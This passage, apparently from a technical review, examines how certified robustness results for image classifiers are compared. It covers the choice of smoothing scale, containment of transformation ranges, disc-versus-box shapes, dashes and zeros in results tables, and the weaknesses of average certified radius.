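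For rotation, whether the ceiling prevents certification depends on the image. The smoothing radius at each sampled angle must exceed M, the largest distance from a rotated image to the nearest sampled one. Li and colleagues use at most 10,000 copies per angle, so the ceiling on this radius is 3.2σ, and an image with a larger M cannot be certified however consistent its votes are. M depends on how finely the method samples the angles, so the best σ does too. The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results for rotations within ±10° combined with brightness changes within ±10%. "Finer points" are the angles used to compute M between neighbouring samples.

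| Sampled angles | Finer points per gap | Average M | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.09 | σ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 2,000 | 0.050 | 70.2% | 65.2% | 61.2% |
| 556 | 200 | 0.131 | 42.0% | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| 56 | 2,000 | 0.322 | 1.2% | 12.6% | 29.2% |
| 56 | 200 | 0.499 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

With the finest sampling, the smallest σ leads the next best by 5 points, but in the second row it trails both of the others by at least 17 points. For σ = 0.05, the ceiling is 0.16. An average M of 0.050 is well below the ceiling, but an average of 0.131 is close to it, so M must exceed the ceiling for many individual images. A comparison of the three classifiers based on only one of these rows would reflect the sampling as much as the classifiers.

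### Reporting the best σ at each radius

Since no single σ suits all radii, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting, at each radius, the highest CRA that a method achieves with any σ. The table does this for three of their methods, with the best σ in brackets.

| ℓ2 radius | Gaussian training | CAT-RS | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3% (0.25) | 76.3% (0.25) | 76.6% (0.25) |
| 0.25 | 66.7% (0.25) | 68.1% (0.25) | 69.1% (0.25) |
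| 0.5 | 50.0% (0.25) | 58.8% (0.25) | 59.3% (0.25) |
| 0.75 | 34.0% (0.5) | 48.2% (0.25) | 48.3% (0.25) |
| 1.0 | 23.8% (1.0) | 38.5% (0.5) | 38.9% (0.5) |
| 1.5 | 13.1% (1.0) | 27.1% (0.5) | 29.0% (0.5) |
| 2.0 | 6.0% (1.0) | 19.3% (1.0) | 20.6% (1.0) |

The argument for the practice is that a developer who knows the required radius would work the same way, fixing the radius first and then building the best model for it. The practice also removes the artificial reversals. CAT-RS no longer drops to zero at radius 1.0, because its entry there comes from σ = 0.5. CAT-RS and the method of Sun and colleagues now rank in the same order in every row, whereas their order depended on the radius when both used σ = 0.5. The margin between them at radius 0.75 is only 0.1 points, however. Gaussian training still leads at radius 0, so one real crossing remains.

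The main objection is that no single model achieves the curve. The last column combines three networks trained on different subsets of the data, because the method dropped 9% of the training images for σ = 0.25, 20% for σ = 0.5 and 42% for σ = 1.0. The first network scores 76.6% at radius 0 but certifies no images beyond radius 0.95. The third scores 20.6% at radius 2.0 but labels only 42.0% of unperturbed images correctly. A reader who took the column for one classifier would expect it to achieve both 76.6% and 20.6%. Choosing a network for each image would not achieve this either without a further certificate, because an attacker could influence the choice.

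Each entry is still a valid guarantee by itself, for its radius and all smaller ones. Problems arise only when someone compares two entries.

The other objection is that luck inflates the result if researchers try several values of σ on the test set and keep the best. Suppose three values of σ are equally good, with a true CRA of 50%, and each is tested on its own random sample of 500 images. The highest of the three estimates will be about 1.9 points too high on average. With 10,000 images the excess is 0.4 points, and testing all three on the same images reduces it further. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing σ on separate validation images and using the test set once.

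Li and colleagues avoided this bias differently, by not tuning σ at all. Their main results list 50.0% for translation with σ = 30, although their own experiment found 55.4% with σ = 40. A rival defense with a tuned σ would gain several points over theirs from the tuning alone. Some values of σ can be ruled out without test images, because the ceiling must exceed the radius. For a radius of 100 pixels and 100,000 copies, σ must be above 26.

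### Deterministic training at 2/255 and 8/255

Deterministic methods have no smoothing scale, but researchers studying ℓ∞ perturbations usually train a separate network for each radius, which has the same effect as choosing the best σ. The customary radii on CIFAR-10 are 2/255 and 8/255. Melis and colleagues compare seven methods at both, five of which appear below. AD-CERT is their own teacher-and-student method. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted sum of an adversarial loss and an IBP loss, and SABR computes IBP bounds over only a small part of the perturbation set. SortNet uses an architecture that limits how fast its outputs can change.

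| Method | CRA at 2/255 | CRA at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 65.08% | 35.84% |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41% | 35.41% |
| SABR | 63.61% | 35.34% |
| SortNet | 56.94% | 40.39% |
| IBP | 55.99% | 35.28% |

SortNet is sixth of the seven at 2/255, 8 points behind AD-CERT, and first at 8/255, 4.5 points ahead. Neither a ceiling nor a sampling budget can explain this reversal. The remaining methods also converge as the radius grows. Plain IBP, the oldest of them, trails the best network built from ordinary ReLU layers by 9.1 points at 2/255 and by 0.6 points at 8/255. On 10,000 test images, each of these figures has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the order of the ReLU methods at 8/255 means little.

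Small margins at 2/255 can also change substantially when a method is retrained. Melis and colleagues use the published figure of 64.60% for CC-DIST, another method that uses a teacher, which puts it half a point behind AD-CERT. When they retrained CC-DIST with their own teacher and software, it reached 59.80%, 5.4 points behind. They acknowledge that more tuning might close part of the gap.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* tests whether such rankings hold when the methods are tuned equally. It searches for each method's Pareto front instead of a single network. The front is the set of networks for which neither certified accuracy nor accuracy on unperturbed images can improve without lowering the other. Each of four methods received 300 trials per benchmark. At 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the combined front. At 8/255, all four methods contribute,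 and IBP and its early successor CROWN-IBP give the best certified accuracy among networks with high accuracy on unperturbed images. The newer methods therefore have a clear advantage only at the smaller radius, and progress at the larger one has been slight since IBP appeared.

The study also measured the effect of tuning on test data, which it describes as common in this field. When the search used a validation set taken from the training images, the fronts were worse than the test-tuned ones in every case. Some of the difference may come from having fewer images to train on, but selection bias would also make the test-tuned fronts look better. Tuning a network on the test set at each radius therefore inflates its score at each radius.

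### Lipschitz networks at the standard ℓ2 radii

For networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, papers usually report certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 255/255, or about 0.14, 0.28, 0.42 and 1.0. The figures for several radii typically come from one trained network, so a row of the table shows how that network's certified accuracy changes with radius. Certification uses no sampling, so the ceiling described above does not apply. An image is certified at radius r if the correct class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than √2·L·r. For L = 1, the required margins at the four radii are 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 1.41.

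Curves can cross here for the same reason as in smoothing, with the margin in place of the vote share. One network may give many images a small margin while another gives fewer images a large one. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such networks, explains that the training loss has to enlarge the margin, since otherwise the certificates are correct but close to zero. The radius at which a network does well therefore depends partly on how strongly the loss favours large margins.

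*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) ranks several Lipschitz designs at each of the four radii. Its test statistic for differences between them is 44 for ordinary accuracy, 89 at 36/255, 101 at 72/255, 126 at 108/255 and 106 at 255/255. The designs thus differ more consistently in certified accuracy than in ordinary accuracy, and most consistently at 108/255. The statistic measures how far apart the average ranks are, so it does not show whether two designs swapped places between radii.

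The accuracy curves of a Lipschitz network and a smoothed network do cross. On unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, the Lipschitz network of Lai and colleagues is 81.1% accurate, compared with 76.6% for the σ = 0.25 smoothed network of Sun and colleagues. The two papers report different radii, but certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. The smoothed network scores 59.3% at radius 0.5, so it scores at least that much at 0.28 and 0.42, where the Lipschitz network scores 55.3% and 40.4%. The Lipschitz network therefore trails from 0.28 onwards, by at least 18.9 points at 0.42. The order at 0.14 is unknown, because the Lipschitz network scores 69.9% and the smoothed network scores somewhere between 69.1% and 76.6%. However, the Lipschitz network's certificates hold with certainty and take far less computation.

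## Comparing certificates that cover different parameter ranges

Papers often certify robustness to the same transformation over different ranges, such as rotations within 30° in one paper and within 50° in another. Readers can still compare the figures if one range contains the other, but the comparison is conclusive only when the wider range has the higher figure, because narrowing a range cannot lower the certified accuracy.

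### The containment rule

Suppose range A contains range B. For a given classifier and test set,

CRA over A ≤ CRA over B.

For the joint CRA, this holds because an image with a certificate at every value in A also has one at every value in B. For the infimum, it holds because the lowest value over A can't be higher than the lowest value over B, which is part of A.

Suppose one classifier has certified accuracy a over a range A, and another has certified accuracy b over a smaller range B contained in A. If a is greater than b, the first classifier has the higher certified accuracy on both ranges, because it has at least a on B and the second has at most b on A.

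If a is less than b, we cannot tell from these figures which classifier has the higher CRA on either range. With a = 60% and b = 70%, the first classifier might reach 85% on B, and the second might drop to 5% on A. The one exception is when the first classifier's accuracy on untransformed images, which its CRA cannot exceed, is below b. If it labels only 65% of those images correctly, it cannot reach 70% on B, so the second classifier has the higher CRA on B.

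### The TSS results table

Li and colleagues apply the rule in the main results table for TSS, their smoothing method. They evaluate TSS over the same range as each competing method or a wider one, and where the range is wider, they print the competing method's range next to that method's score. The competing methods below include Interval, which encloses the transformed images in plain intervals, and Semantify-NN, which performs the transformation in a layer added in front of the network so that an ordinary norm-based verifier can handle it.

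| Dataset and transformation | TSS | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation | 97.4% within ±50° | DeepG: at most 85.8% within ±30° |
| MNIST, rotation | 97.4% within ±50° | Interval: at most 6.0% within ±30° |
| MNIST, contrast and brightness | 97.6% within ±50% each | DeepG: at most 0.4% within ±30% each |
| MNIST, contrast and brightness | 97.6% within ±50% each | Semantify-NN: at most 74% within ±5% contrast, ±50% brightness |
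| CIFAR-10, contrast and brightness | 82.4% within ±40% each | DeepG: 0.0% within ±30% each |

TSS certifies 97.4% of MNIST images for rotations within ±50°, so it certifies at least 97.4% within ±30°. DeepG certifies 85.8% within ±30°, so TSS has higher certified accuracy on both ranges.

The rule shows which method is ahead but not by how much. On CIFAR-10, TSS scores 70.6% within ±10° and 63.6% within ±30°, while DeepG scores 62.5% and 10.6%. Comparing TSS at ±30° with DeepG at ±10° correctly puts TSS ahead, but by only 1.1 points. When both methods are compared over the same range, TSS leads by 8.1 points at ±10° and 53 points at ±30°.

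Semantify-NN's developers published average certified angles instead of CRA, so Li and colleagues converted them to upper bounds on CRA. On MNIST, the average is 46.24°. If more than 92.48% of the images had a certificate reaching 50°, those images alone would push the average above 0.9248 × 50° = 46.24°. Semantify-NN's CRA within ±50° is therefore at most 92.48% (Markov's inequality), which is below the 97.4% for TSS. An upper bound can show that a method's CRA is lower than another's, but not that it is higher.

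A win under the containment rule applies only to the classifier and settings that produced the rival's figure. For example, DeepG later reached 98% on MNIST rotations within ±30° by using 60 subintervals. TSS's 97.4% covers the wider range but is lower, so the rule can't determine which of these two results is stronger.

### Discs and boxes

A range over two parameters has a shape as well as a size. Li and colleagues limit the total distance of a translation, so their range is a disc. Korzh and colleagues limit the horizontal and vertical shifts separately, so theirs is a square. If each shift is limited to ±a pixels, the corners of the square lie a√2 pixels from the centre, about 41% farther than the middle of each side.

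A disc of radius r contains a box of ±a only if r is at least a√2, and fits inside it only if r is at most a. For example, a disc of radius 100 pixels contains a box of ±70 pixels and fits inside a box of ±100 pixels. If the box is ±85 pixels, neither contains the other, so the containment rule can't be used to compare the two certificates.

Mistaking a disc for a box, or the reverse, can greatly change the result. With Gaussian noise of σ = 50 pixels, an image needs a vote share of 87% to be certified over a disc of radius 56 pixels, but 94% over a box of ±56 pixels, because the box's corners lie farther from the centre. The effect grows with the number of parameters, since the corners of an n-dimensional box with equal sides are √n times as far from the centre as the middles of its faces.

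### Transformations that share a name

The containment rule also requires both papers to apply the same transformation. The TSS limit of 36 for blur on ImageNet is a squared kernel radius, so it corresponds to a radius of 6. Korzh and colleagues give a range from 1 to 4 for r_b, which they define only as the blur parameter. In squared units, their upper limit is 16 if r_b is the kernel radius and 4 if r_b is already squared. Both possible ranges lie inside the TSS range, so the rule still applies. However, comparing 36 directly with 4 would overstate the ratio between the limits fourfold if r_b is the kernel radius.

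For contrast and brightness together, the order of the two steps matters. In the theorem of Li and colleagues, the shift comes first and the contrast factor multiplies the result, whereas the notation for their results table multiplies first. Take a pixel of value 0.5 and a shift of 0.4:

| Contrast factor | Multiply, then shift | Shift, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

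If the brightness shift is applied before the contrast multiplication, the effective shift is 0.56 at the high contrast factor and 0.24 at the low one, compared with 0.4 at both if multiplication comes first. Two papers could therefore both state "contrast ±40%, brightness ±40%" but certify different sets, neither of which contains the other. An evaluator can convert between the two orders by dividing the shift by the contrast factor, but the converted range is no longer a box.

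Semantify-NN's certificates also include clipping, and those of TSS do not. An ordinary image file cannot store a pixel value above 1, so an attacker who brightens a file by 0.4 turns a pixel of 0.8 into 1.0 instead of 1.2. If the defense then adds a random shift of −0.3, the result is 0.7 with clipping and 0.9 without. The smoothing theorem for brightness requires the two shifts to add up to a single shift, and with clipping they do not. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is the one comparison in their table where their setting is neither the same nor strictly stronger, so 97.6% against 74% does not prove that TSS is better. They suggest treating the clipping limits as two further parameters to certify.

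Padding, which fills the area that a moved image leaves empty, can determine whether a method applies. The smoothing theorem for translation requires this area to be filled with reflected content. If it is filled with black pixels, content that leaves the frame is lost, so two shifts no longer combine into a single shift. For rotation, Li and colleagues make the padding irrelevant by blackening everything outside the largest centred circle before classification, which removes about 21% of a square image.

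### Guarantees of different strength

Two figures for the same range may also apply to different attackers. DistSPT's 16% on ImageNet rotations, for example, is for a "worst-of-10" attack, which draws ten random angles and uses the most harmful. If 1% of the angles in the range fool the classifier on some image, ten random draws miss all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, whereas an attacker who can search the range will find one.

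A certificate against every angle also covers ten random ones, so TSS, with 30.4% against every angle, is ahead of the method with 16% against random angles under both kinds of attack. If TSS had the 16% and the other method the 30.4%, the scores would not be enough to tell which method is better.

Korzh and colleagues mention related methods, such as CC-Cert, that estimate the probability that a model fails when the attack's parameters are random. This probability can be very small even if an attacker who chooses the parameters would always succeed, so it belongs in a separate column from worst-case CRA.

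The paper that introduced DistSPT also describes IndivSPT, which starts from an image that someone may already have transformed and certifies that its label matches the label of the unseen original. This suits a deployed system, which receives only the possibly altered image. TSS instead starts from the original image and certifies that no transformed version changes the label. Li and colleagues leave IndivSPT out of their table because the two goals are not comparable.

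A certificate may also apply to a different classifier built from the same network. For translations of up to 100 pixels on ImageNet, Li and colleagues list 50.0% for TSS and 43.2% for VeriVis, which they ran on their own trained networks. VeriVis checks every whole-pixel shift, and an exhaustive check can't find fewer robust images than a valid certificate for the same classifier, apart from rare sampling errors. The 43.2% must therefore describe another classifier, presumably the network without smoothing. TSS's 6.8-point lead comes from the smoothing as well as the method of proof.

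### Dashes and zeros

A zero in a results table should mean that the method was run and certified no images. A dash means that there is no number, for reasons that vary by paper. Li and colleagues use it for settings that a competing method cannot support, and Korzh and colleagues use it where the method "does not certify the model against the given distribution parameters".

Neither definition fits every dash. For CIFAR-10 rotations, the TSS table has a dash for Semantify-NN within ±10° but a bound of 49.37% within ±30°. That bound corresponds to an average certified angle of 14.8°, so Semantify-NN must certify some images within ±10°. The table probably has a dash there because Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of 148%, which is useless.

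Li and colleagues also treat the two symbols alike when they summarize their progress on contrast and brightness. They describe an improvement from 0.0% to 82.4% on CIFAR-10, where competing methods had been tried and had failed, and from 0% to 61.4% on ImageNet, where no competing method had a result.

The next table gives the ImageNet results that Korzh and colleagues report for General Lipschitz, TSS and GSmooth. The last column gives the TSS result from Li and colleagues for comparison.

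| Transformation and range | General Lipschitz | TSS | GSmooth | TSS according to Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±0.4 | 69% | 68% | 67% | 70.0%, same range |
| Contrast, 0.6 to 1.4 | 68% | – | 67% | 63.6%, same range |
| Blur, 1 to 4 | 59% | 59% | 0% | 51.6%, squared radius up to 36 |
| Translation, ±56 pixels per axis | 49% | 28% | 45% | 50.0%, distance up to 100 |
| Contrast 0.6 to 1.4, brightness ±0.4 | 62% | 59% | 62% | 61.4%, same range |
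| Brightness ±0.2, translation ±56 | 46% | 2% | – | – |

TSS has a dash for contrast, although Li and colleagues report CRAs of 58.4%, 63.6% and 65.0% on exactly this range at three noise scales. GSmooth has a zero for blur, as it does on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The theorem in *GSmooth* covers Gaussian blur, so the zero is a result of these runs rather than a limit of the method.

A dash can even hide a loss. Korzh and colleagues also certify a combination of four transformations: translation within ±3 pixels, blur from 1 to 3, brightness within ±0.1 and contrast from 0.95 to 1.05. General Lipschitz scores 20%, and all its rivals have dashes. Li and colleagues certify the same four transformations on ImageNet, with translation up to 10 pixels, squared blur radius up to 10, and brightness and contrast within ±20%. This range contains the other one:

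- The corners of the translation box lie 4.2 pixels out, well inside the disc of 10.
- The blur parameter squared is at most 9, and smaller still if 3 is already the square.
- The brightness and contrast ranges fit with room to spare, whichever comes first.

TSS scores 32.8% on the larger range. If the padding is the same, it therefore leads by at least 12.8 points on the smaller range, which is more than four standard errors for two samples of 500 images.

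For contrast from 0.8 to 1.2 with translation within ±25 pixels, General Lipschitz scores 9% and every other method has a dash instead of a score. Korzh and colleagues call their method the state of the art for this combination, but a score of 9% with nothing to compare it to is weak evidence that it is better than the other methods. They explain that such heavy smoothing often leaves the correct class with less than half the vote, and their theorem cannot certify those images.

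### Why TSS drops from 50% to 28% on translation

The translation row conflicts with the containment rule. The corners of the ±56 box lie 79 pixels from the centre, so the disc of radius 100 pixels contains the box. The classifier that scored 50.0% on the disc must therefore score at least 50.0% on the box, but Korzh and colleagues report 28% for TSS. That is 110 fewer images out of 500, a gap far too large to come from the choice of test images. The difference in range cannot explain it either, because the smaller range should have raised the score.

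Something else must differ between the two evaluations. The papers give these settings:

| Setting | Li and colleagues | Korzh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Range | distance up to 100 pixels | ±56 pixels per axis |
| Smoothing scale σ | 30 pixels | 50 pixels |
| Noisy copies per image | 100,000 | 1,000 for General Lipschitz |
| Padding | reflection | not stated |
| Classifier | fine-tuned from an existing ImageNet network | ResNet-50, fine-tuned for two epochs |
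| CRA for TSS | 50.0% | 28% |

Korzh and colleagues say little about how they ran TSS, but their timings suggest that it used about as many copies as their own method, General Lipschitz. Certifying 500 images for translation took 1,505 seconds with TSS and 1,452 with General Lipschitz. The small sample can't account for much of the drop, because at σ = 50 it raises the share of copies that must agree at the corners only from about 95% to about 97%. A different padding rule or a less well trained classifier could have a larger effect, but neither paper contains an experiment that isolates the cause. Comparing the two groups' published code might show it.

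With Gaussian noise, General Lipschitz and TSS have the same certification condition for translation, so they should certify the same images if they use the same network, noise and padding. The theorems therefore don't explain why General Lipschitz scores 49% and TSS 28% in the same row.

In the row for brightness and translation, the table gives 46% for General Lipschitz, but the CRA over the box should be zero. The translation noise has σ = 30, and with 1,000 copies even a unanimous vote certifies at most 74 pixels. The corners of the box are 79 pixels out, so no image can have a certificate there. Either the run used a different range, σ or sample count from those printed, or the program certified more than the theorem allows. The paper's pseudocode produces a doubled radius, which would cause such over-certification if the experiments used that version.

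The two papers establish a narrower result than the table suggests. General Lipschitz beats one retrained version of TSS by 21 points on the ±56 box. If the padding is the same, the original TSS classifier scores at least 50.0% on that box, so General Lipschitz has no lead over it.

### When neither set contains the other

Some methods certify sets with such different shapes that no choice of size makes them equivalent. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary isotropic smoothing, which adds equal noise in all directions, with smoothing whose noise follows the variation between similar images.

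For each test image, their method finds the 500 most similar images in the training data and computes the directions in which they vary. It adds noise only along these directions, in proportion to the variation. After dividing the coordinate along each direction by the neighbours' standard deviation, the noise is equally strong in all these directions, so the usual formula gives a ball of radius r. In pixel space, this ball becomes an ellipsoid that extends r times the standard deviation along each of these directions and has no thickness in any other.

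They tested both methods on a classifier that detects smiles in CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. The figures are averages over five runs on the same 100 images.

| Noise scale σ | Isotropic | Manifold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 94.0% | 93.0% | −1.0 |
| 0.05 | 91.25% | 92.25% | +1.0 |
| 0.10 | 83.75% | 92.0% | +8.25 |
| 1.0 | 50.0% | 84.25% | +34.25 |

The isotropic method leads by one image at σ = 0.02 and trails by about eight at σ = 0.10. Because σ is a noise scale and not a radius that the certificates must reach, this reversal is not a crossing of two CRA curves. The percentages count every correctly classified image with a certificate of any size.

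The two methods also add different amounts of noise at the same σ. On the related CelebA dataset, noise at σ = 0.10 has a typical length of 38.8 for the isotropic method and 6.05 for the manifold method. Niazi and colleagues repeated the comparison with isotropic noise scaled down to the same length as the manifold noise. At a nominal σ of 0.10, isotropic accuracy rose from 72% to 92%, equal to the manifold method's accuracy, so the entire gap at that setting came from the amount of noise.

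At a nominal 1.0, the scaled-down isotropic noise reached 47% and the manifold method reached 86%. Isotropic noise of the same length, restricted to the same 500 directions, reached 82%. So most of the advantage at this level comes from leaving out the other directions, and only 4 points from adjusting the noise within the 500.

Comparing certified radii instead does not help, because the two methods measure them in different units. At σ = 0.10 on CelebA-HQ, the average radius is 0.141 for isotropic smoothing and 0.146 for manifold smoothing. The isotropic radius is a distance in pixel space that applies in any direction, while the manifold radius is a multiple of the neighbours' standard deviation. A manifold radius of 0.146 therefore extends 0.73 in pixel space where that deviation is 5, but only about 0.0015 where it is 0.01.

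A larger radius does not imply a more useful classifier. On CelebA at σ = 1.0, the isotropic method has the larger average radius, 1.50 compared with 1.16, but its classifier predicts "no smile" for every image, which is correct for 45% of them.

Comparing volumes can't measure robustness either, for a similar reason. When two regions have different numbers of dimensions, which one has the larger volume can depend on the unit of brightness. Niazi and colleagues compute the volume of a region one noise scale wide, and warn that volumes in spaces of different dimension are not directly comparable. For a CelebA-HQ image, the isotropic region has 786,432 dimensions, one per pixel value, while the manifold region has 500. At σ = 0.10, the natural logarithms of their volumes are about −6.03 million and −1,380, which seems to make the manifold region far larger. If pixel values ran from 0 to 10,000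 instead of 0 to 1, the logarithms would be about +1.21 million and +3,200, and the isotropic region would be larger.

Checking whether one certified region contains the other is of limited use here too. The ellipsoid is flat, so it never contains a ball in pixel space. A ball contains the ellipsoid if its radius is at least the ellipsoid's longest half-axis. Even then, neither certificate implies the other, because they belong to different smoothed classifiers. As with other input-dependent noise, the manifold certificate would not cover a deployed system that recomputed the noise from the altered image's neighbours.

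A fair test would fix one set of changes for each image, such as an ellipsoid of a given size, and count how many images each method certifies against every change in the set. To certify an image, the isotropic method would need a radius at least as long as the ellipsoid's longest half-axis. The result would apply to changes that resemble natural variation, but not to arbitrary pixel noise.

### A procedure for comparing two methods

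1. **Write both ranges in the same terms.** Convert units, and check the formula, the order of combined transformations, clipping, padding and interpolation. If the transformations differ, the published scores cannot decide the matter, and the evaluator should go to step 3.
2. **Check for containment.** If the higher score belongs to the larger range and its guarantee is at least as strong, that classifier wins on both ranges. No new experiment is necessary unless the size of the lead matters or a better version of the rival may exist.
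3. **Choose a common range.** It should come from the task and not from either paper. If each image has a published radius, the evaluator can recompute CRA for any disc or box without running the networks again.
4. **Reproduce the rival's published result.** Run it first on its own range with its own settings. For TSS on translation, this would show whether the new set-up still reaches 50.0% before anyone changes the range.
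5. **Retune both methods for the common range.** Give them the same effort and choose σ, training settings and subinterval counts on validation images. For smoothing, use the same number of noisy copies.
6. **Test both on the same images.** Publish which images each method certifies, and use a zero only where a method ran and certified none.

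## Averages over the sweep and full curves as alternatives

An infimum depends on where the range ends, so many papers also report an average over all radii, usually the average certified radius (ACR). This is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) adopted it in *MACER* because certified accuracy changes with the radius, which makes two models hard to compare unless one is better at every radius.

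### ACR is the area under the curve

Let Rᵢ be the certified radius of image i, or zero if the classifier mislabels it. A correctly labelled image counts towards CRA(r) at every r from 0 to Rᵢ and at no larger r, so it adds a strip of length Rᵢ and height 1/n to the area under the CRA curve. Adding up the strips gives

∫ CRA(r) dr = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ = ACR.

Zhai and colleagues state this identity, and their results agree with it. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, their network has a CRA of 81%, 71%, 59% and 43% at radii 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and zero at 1.0. Since the curve never rises, the area under it is between 0.43 and 0.64, and the reported ACR of 0.556 falls in that range. *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (2026) proves the same identity for an unrelated rate that depends on a threshold, and calls it an instance of the layer-cake representation.

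If the range ends at radius s, the average CRA over it is the mean of min(Rᵢ, s), divided by s. Similarly, for rotations within ±30°, the average CRA is the average share of the 60° interval that an image's certificate covers.

Very different curves can have the same area. Suppose classifiers A and B are each tested on ten images:

| Classifier | Certified radii | ACR | CRA at 0.4 | CRA at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
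| A | 0.5 for all ten images | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1.0 for five images, five mislabelled | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 is a milder case. CAT-RS has an ACR of 0.757 and Sun et al.'s method has 0.760, but CAT-RS leads by 3.0 points at radius 0 and trails by 2.4 points at radius 1.75.

### Rescaling the parameter

An average also depends on the scale used for the parameter. Evaluators may describe a blur by its kernel radius b, by b², or by log b. Each scale covers the same blurred images, so CRA takes the same values and has the same infimum, but the average changes because rescaling stretches some parts of the range and compresses others. An average over h(b) weights each b by the slope of h at that point. The slope of log b is 1/b, so mild blurs get more weight than in an average over b.

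Suppose the range is b = 1 to 4. Classifier A has a CRA of 80% up to b = 2 and 40% beyond it, while classifier B has 55% throughout.

| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over b² | 48% | 55% |
| Average over b | 53% | 55% |
| Average over log b | 60% | 55% |
| Infimum on any of these scales | 40% | 55% |

B has the higher average on two of the scales and A on the third. Often no scale is obviously correct. For gamma factors from 0.5 to 2, values below 1 make up a third of the range on a linear scale and half of it on a logarithmic one.

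An ℓ2 radius is a distance, so its scale is less arbitrary, but researchers still average over it in different ways. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies how much certified accuracy drops with fewer noisy copies, and averages the drop evenly over required vote shares from 50% to 100%. This gives half the weight to radii below 0.67σ. Averaging evenly over radii up to the ceiling for 100,000 copies would give them only 18%.

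*Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) divides ACR by σ, because the appropriate amount of noise there depends on the size of the numbers that represent each item. On images, dividing by σ can reverse a ranking. For CAT-RS on CIFAR-10, ACR rises from 0.562 at σ = 0.25 to 0.757 at 0.5 and 0.815 at 1.0, but ACR/σ falls from 2.25 to 1.51 and 0.82.

### The case against ACR

Sun and colleagues argue that the field should stop using ACR for randomized smoothing. They prove that a classifier that gives every image the same label can reach any ACR, however large, if the evaluator draws enough noisy copies. With K classes, at least one image in K belongs to the most common class. A classifier that always outputs that class gets a unanimous vote on every image, so

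ACR ≥ (σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)),

which grows without limit as N increases. To exceed a target M, N must be greater than ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ). (The proof in the paper prints this fraction upside down.)

However, the growth is extremely slow. On CIFAR-10, with ten equally common classes, σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies per image, the constant classifier's ACR is 0.19. Matching CAT-RS's 0.757 would take more than 10⁵² copies. The problem is more realistic with two classes. For example, the smile detector that answered "no smile" for every portrait had a larger average radius than its rival.

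They also argue that ACR gives a lot of weight to easy images. With σ = 1 and 100,000 copies, raising an image's vote share p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases its radius from 2.3 to 3.0, the same gain as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76. The slope of the radius formula is 2.5σ just above p_A = 0.5, about 37σ at 0.99 and about 300σ at 0.999. An image with p_A below 0.5 contributes nothing, so small improvements on the hardest images leave ACR unchanged.

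A toy example shows how the ranking can depend on the number of noisy copies. The data have two equally common classes, and the parameters are σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier always gives the same label, and the other gives the correct label on 90% of the noisy copies of every image.

| Noisy copies | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
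| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead. At 100,000 copies its ACR is about 1.90, compared with 1.26 for a classifier that labels every image correctly.

To test whether this weighting has affected training methods, Sun and colleagues compared the average size of the weight adjustments that easy images (p_A above 0.5) and hard images (below 0.5) produce during training. The ratio of easy to hard is 0.45 for Gaussian training and 4.28 for CAT-RS, which had the highest ACR of the earlier methods. Three other methods fall between 0.78 and 1.00.

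Their own method, which drops hard images entirely, reached the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise scales. It led CAT-RS by only 0.002 at σ = 0.25 and 0.003 at σ = 0.5, about the size of the variation between training runs, but by 0.029 at σ = 1.0. On ImageNet, it achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's gain in ACR over Gaussian training. They warn that a face recognition system could likewise have a high ACR while consistently failing on some difficult faces.

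Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers, ten of which claimed a new state of the art. Eight of those ten reported ACR, but seven of the eight did not improve CRA at every radius, and Sun and colleagues count those seven claims as resting on ACR alone. That description is somewhat harsh. In *MACER*, for example, which is one of the seven, Zhai and colleagues also report CRA at each radius, acknowledge that their method does worse at some radii, and show that it trains faster.

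The ACR lead reported in *MACER* has not held up well, though. Zhai and colleagues found their method ahead of SmoothAdv at all three noise scales, by 0.018, 0.017 and 0.005, but Sun and colleagues found SmoothAdv ahead at all three, by 0.015, 0.004 and 0.030. Sun and colleagues used published models where they could and retrained the others, so the two sets of results may come from different networks.

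### What an average is good for

ACR uses the whole curve, so the result cannot depend on one well-chosen cut-off. It also changes whenever an image's certified radius changes, whereas CRA at 0.5 changes only when an image's certified radius crosses 0.5. An average suits a developer who does not yet know what radius an application will need. If every radius from 0 to s is equally likely to be required, the average CRA over that range is the expected CRA at the required radius. The attacker can still choose the worst perturbation within that radius.

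Some of the objections also apply to CRA. CRA at a fixed radius depends on the number of copies, and a constant classifier on CIFAR-10 has a CRA of 10% at every radius up to the ceiling, where many good classifiers score less. The comparison between 0.99 and 0.76 depends on measuring progress in vote shares. The extra distance an attacker has to move is the same in both cases.

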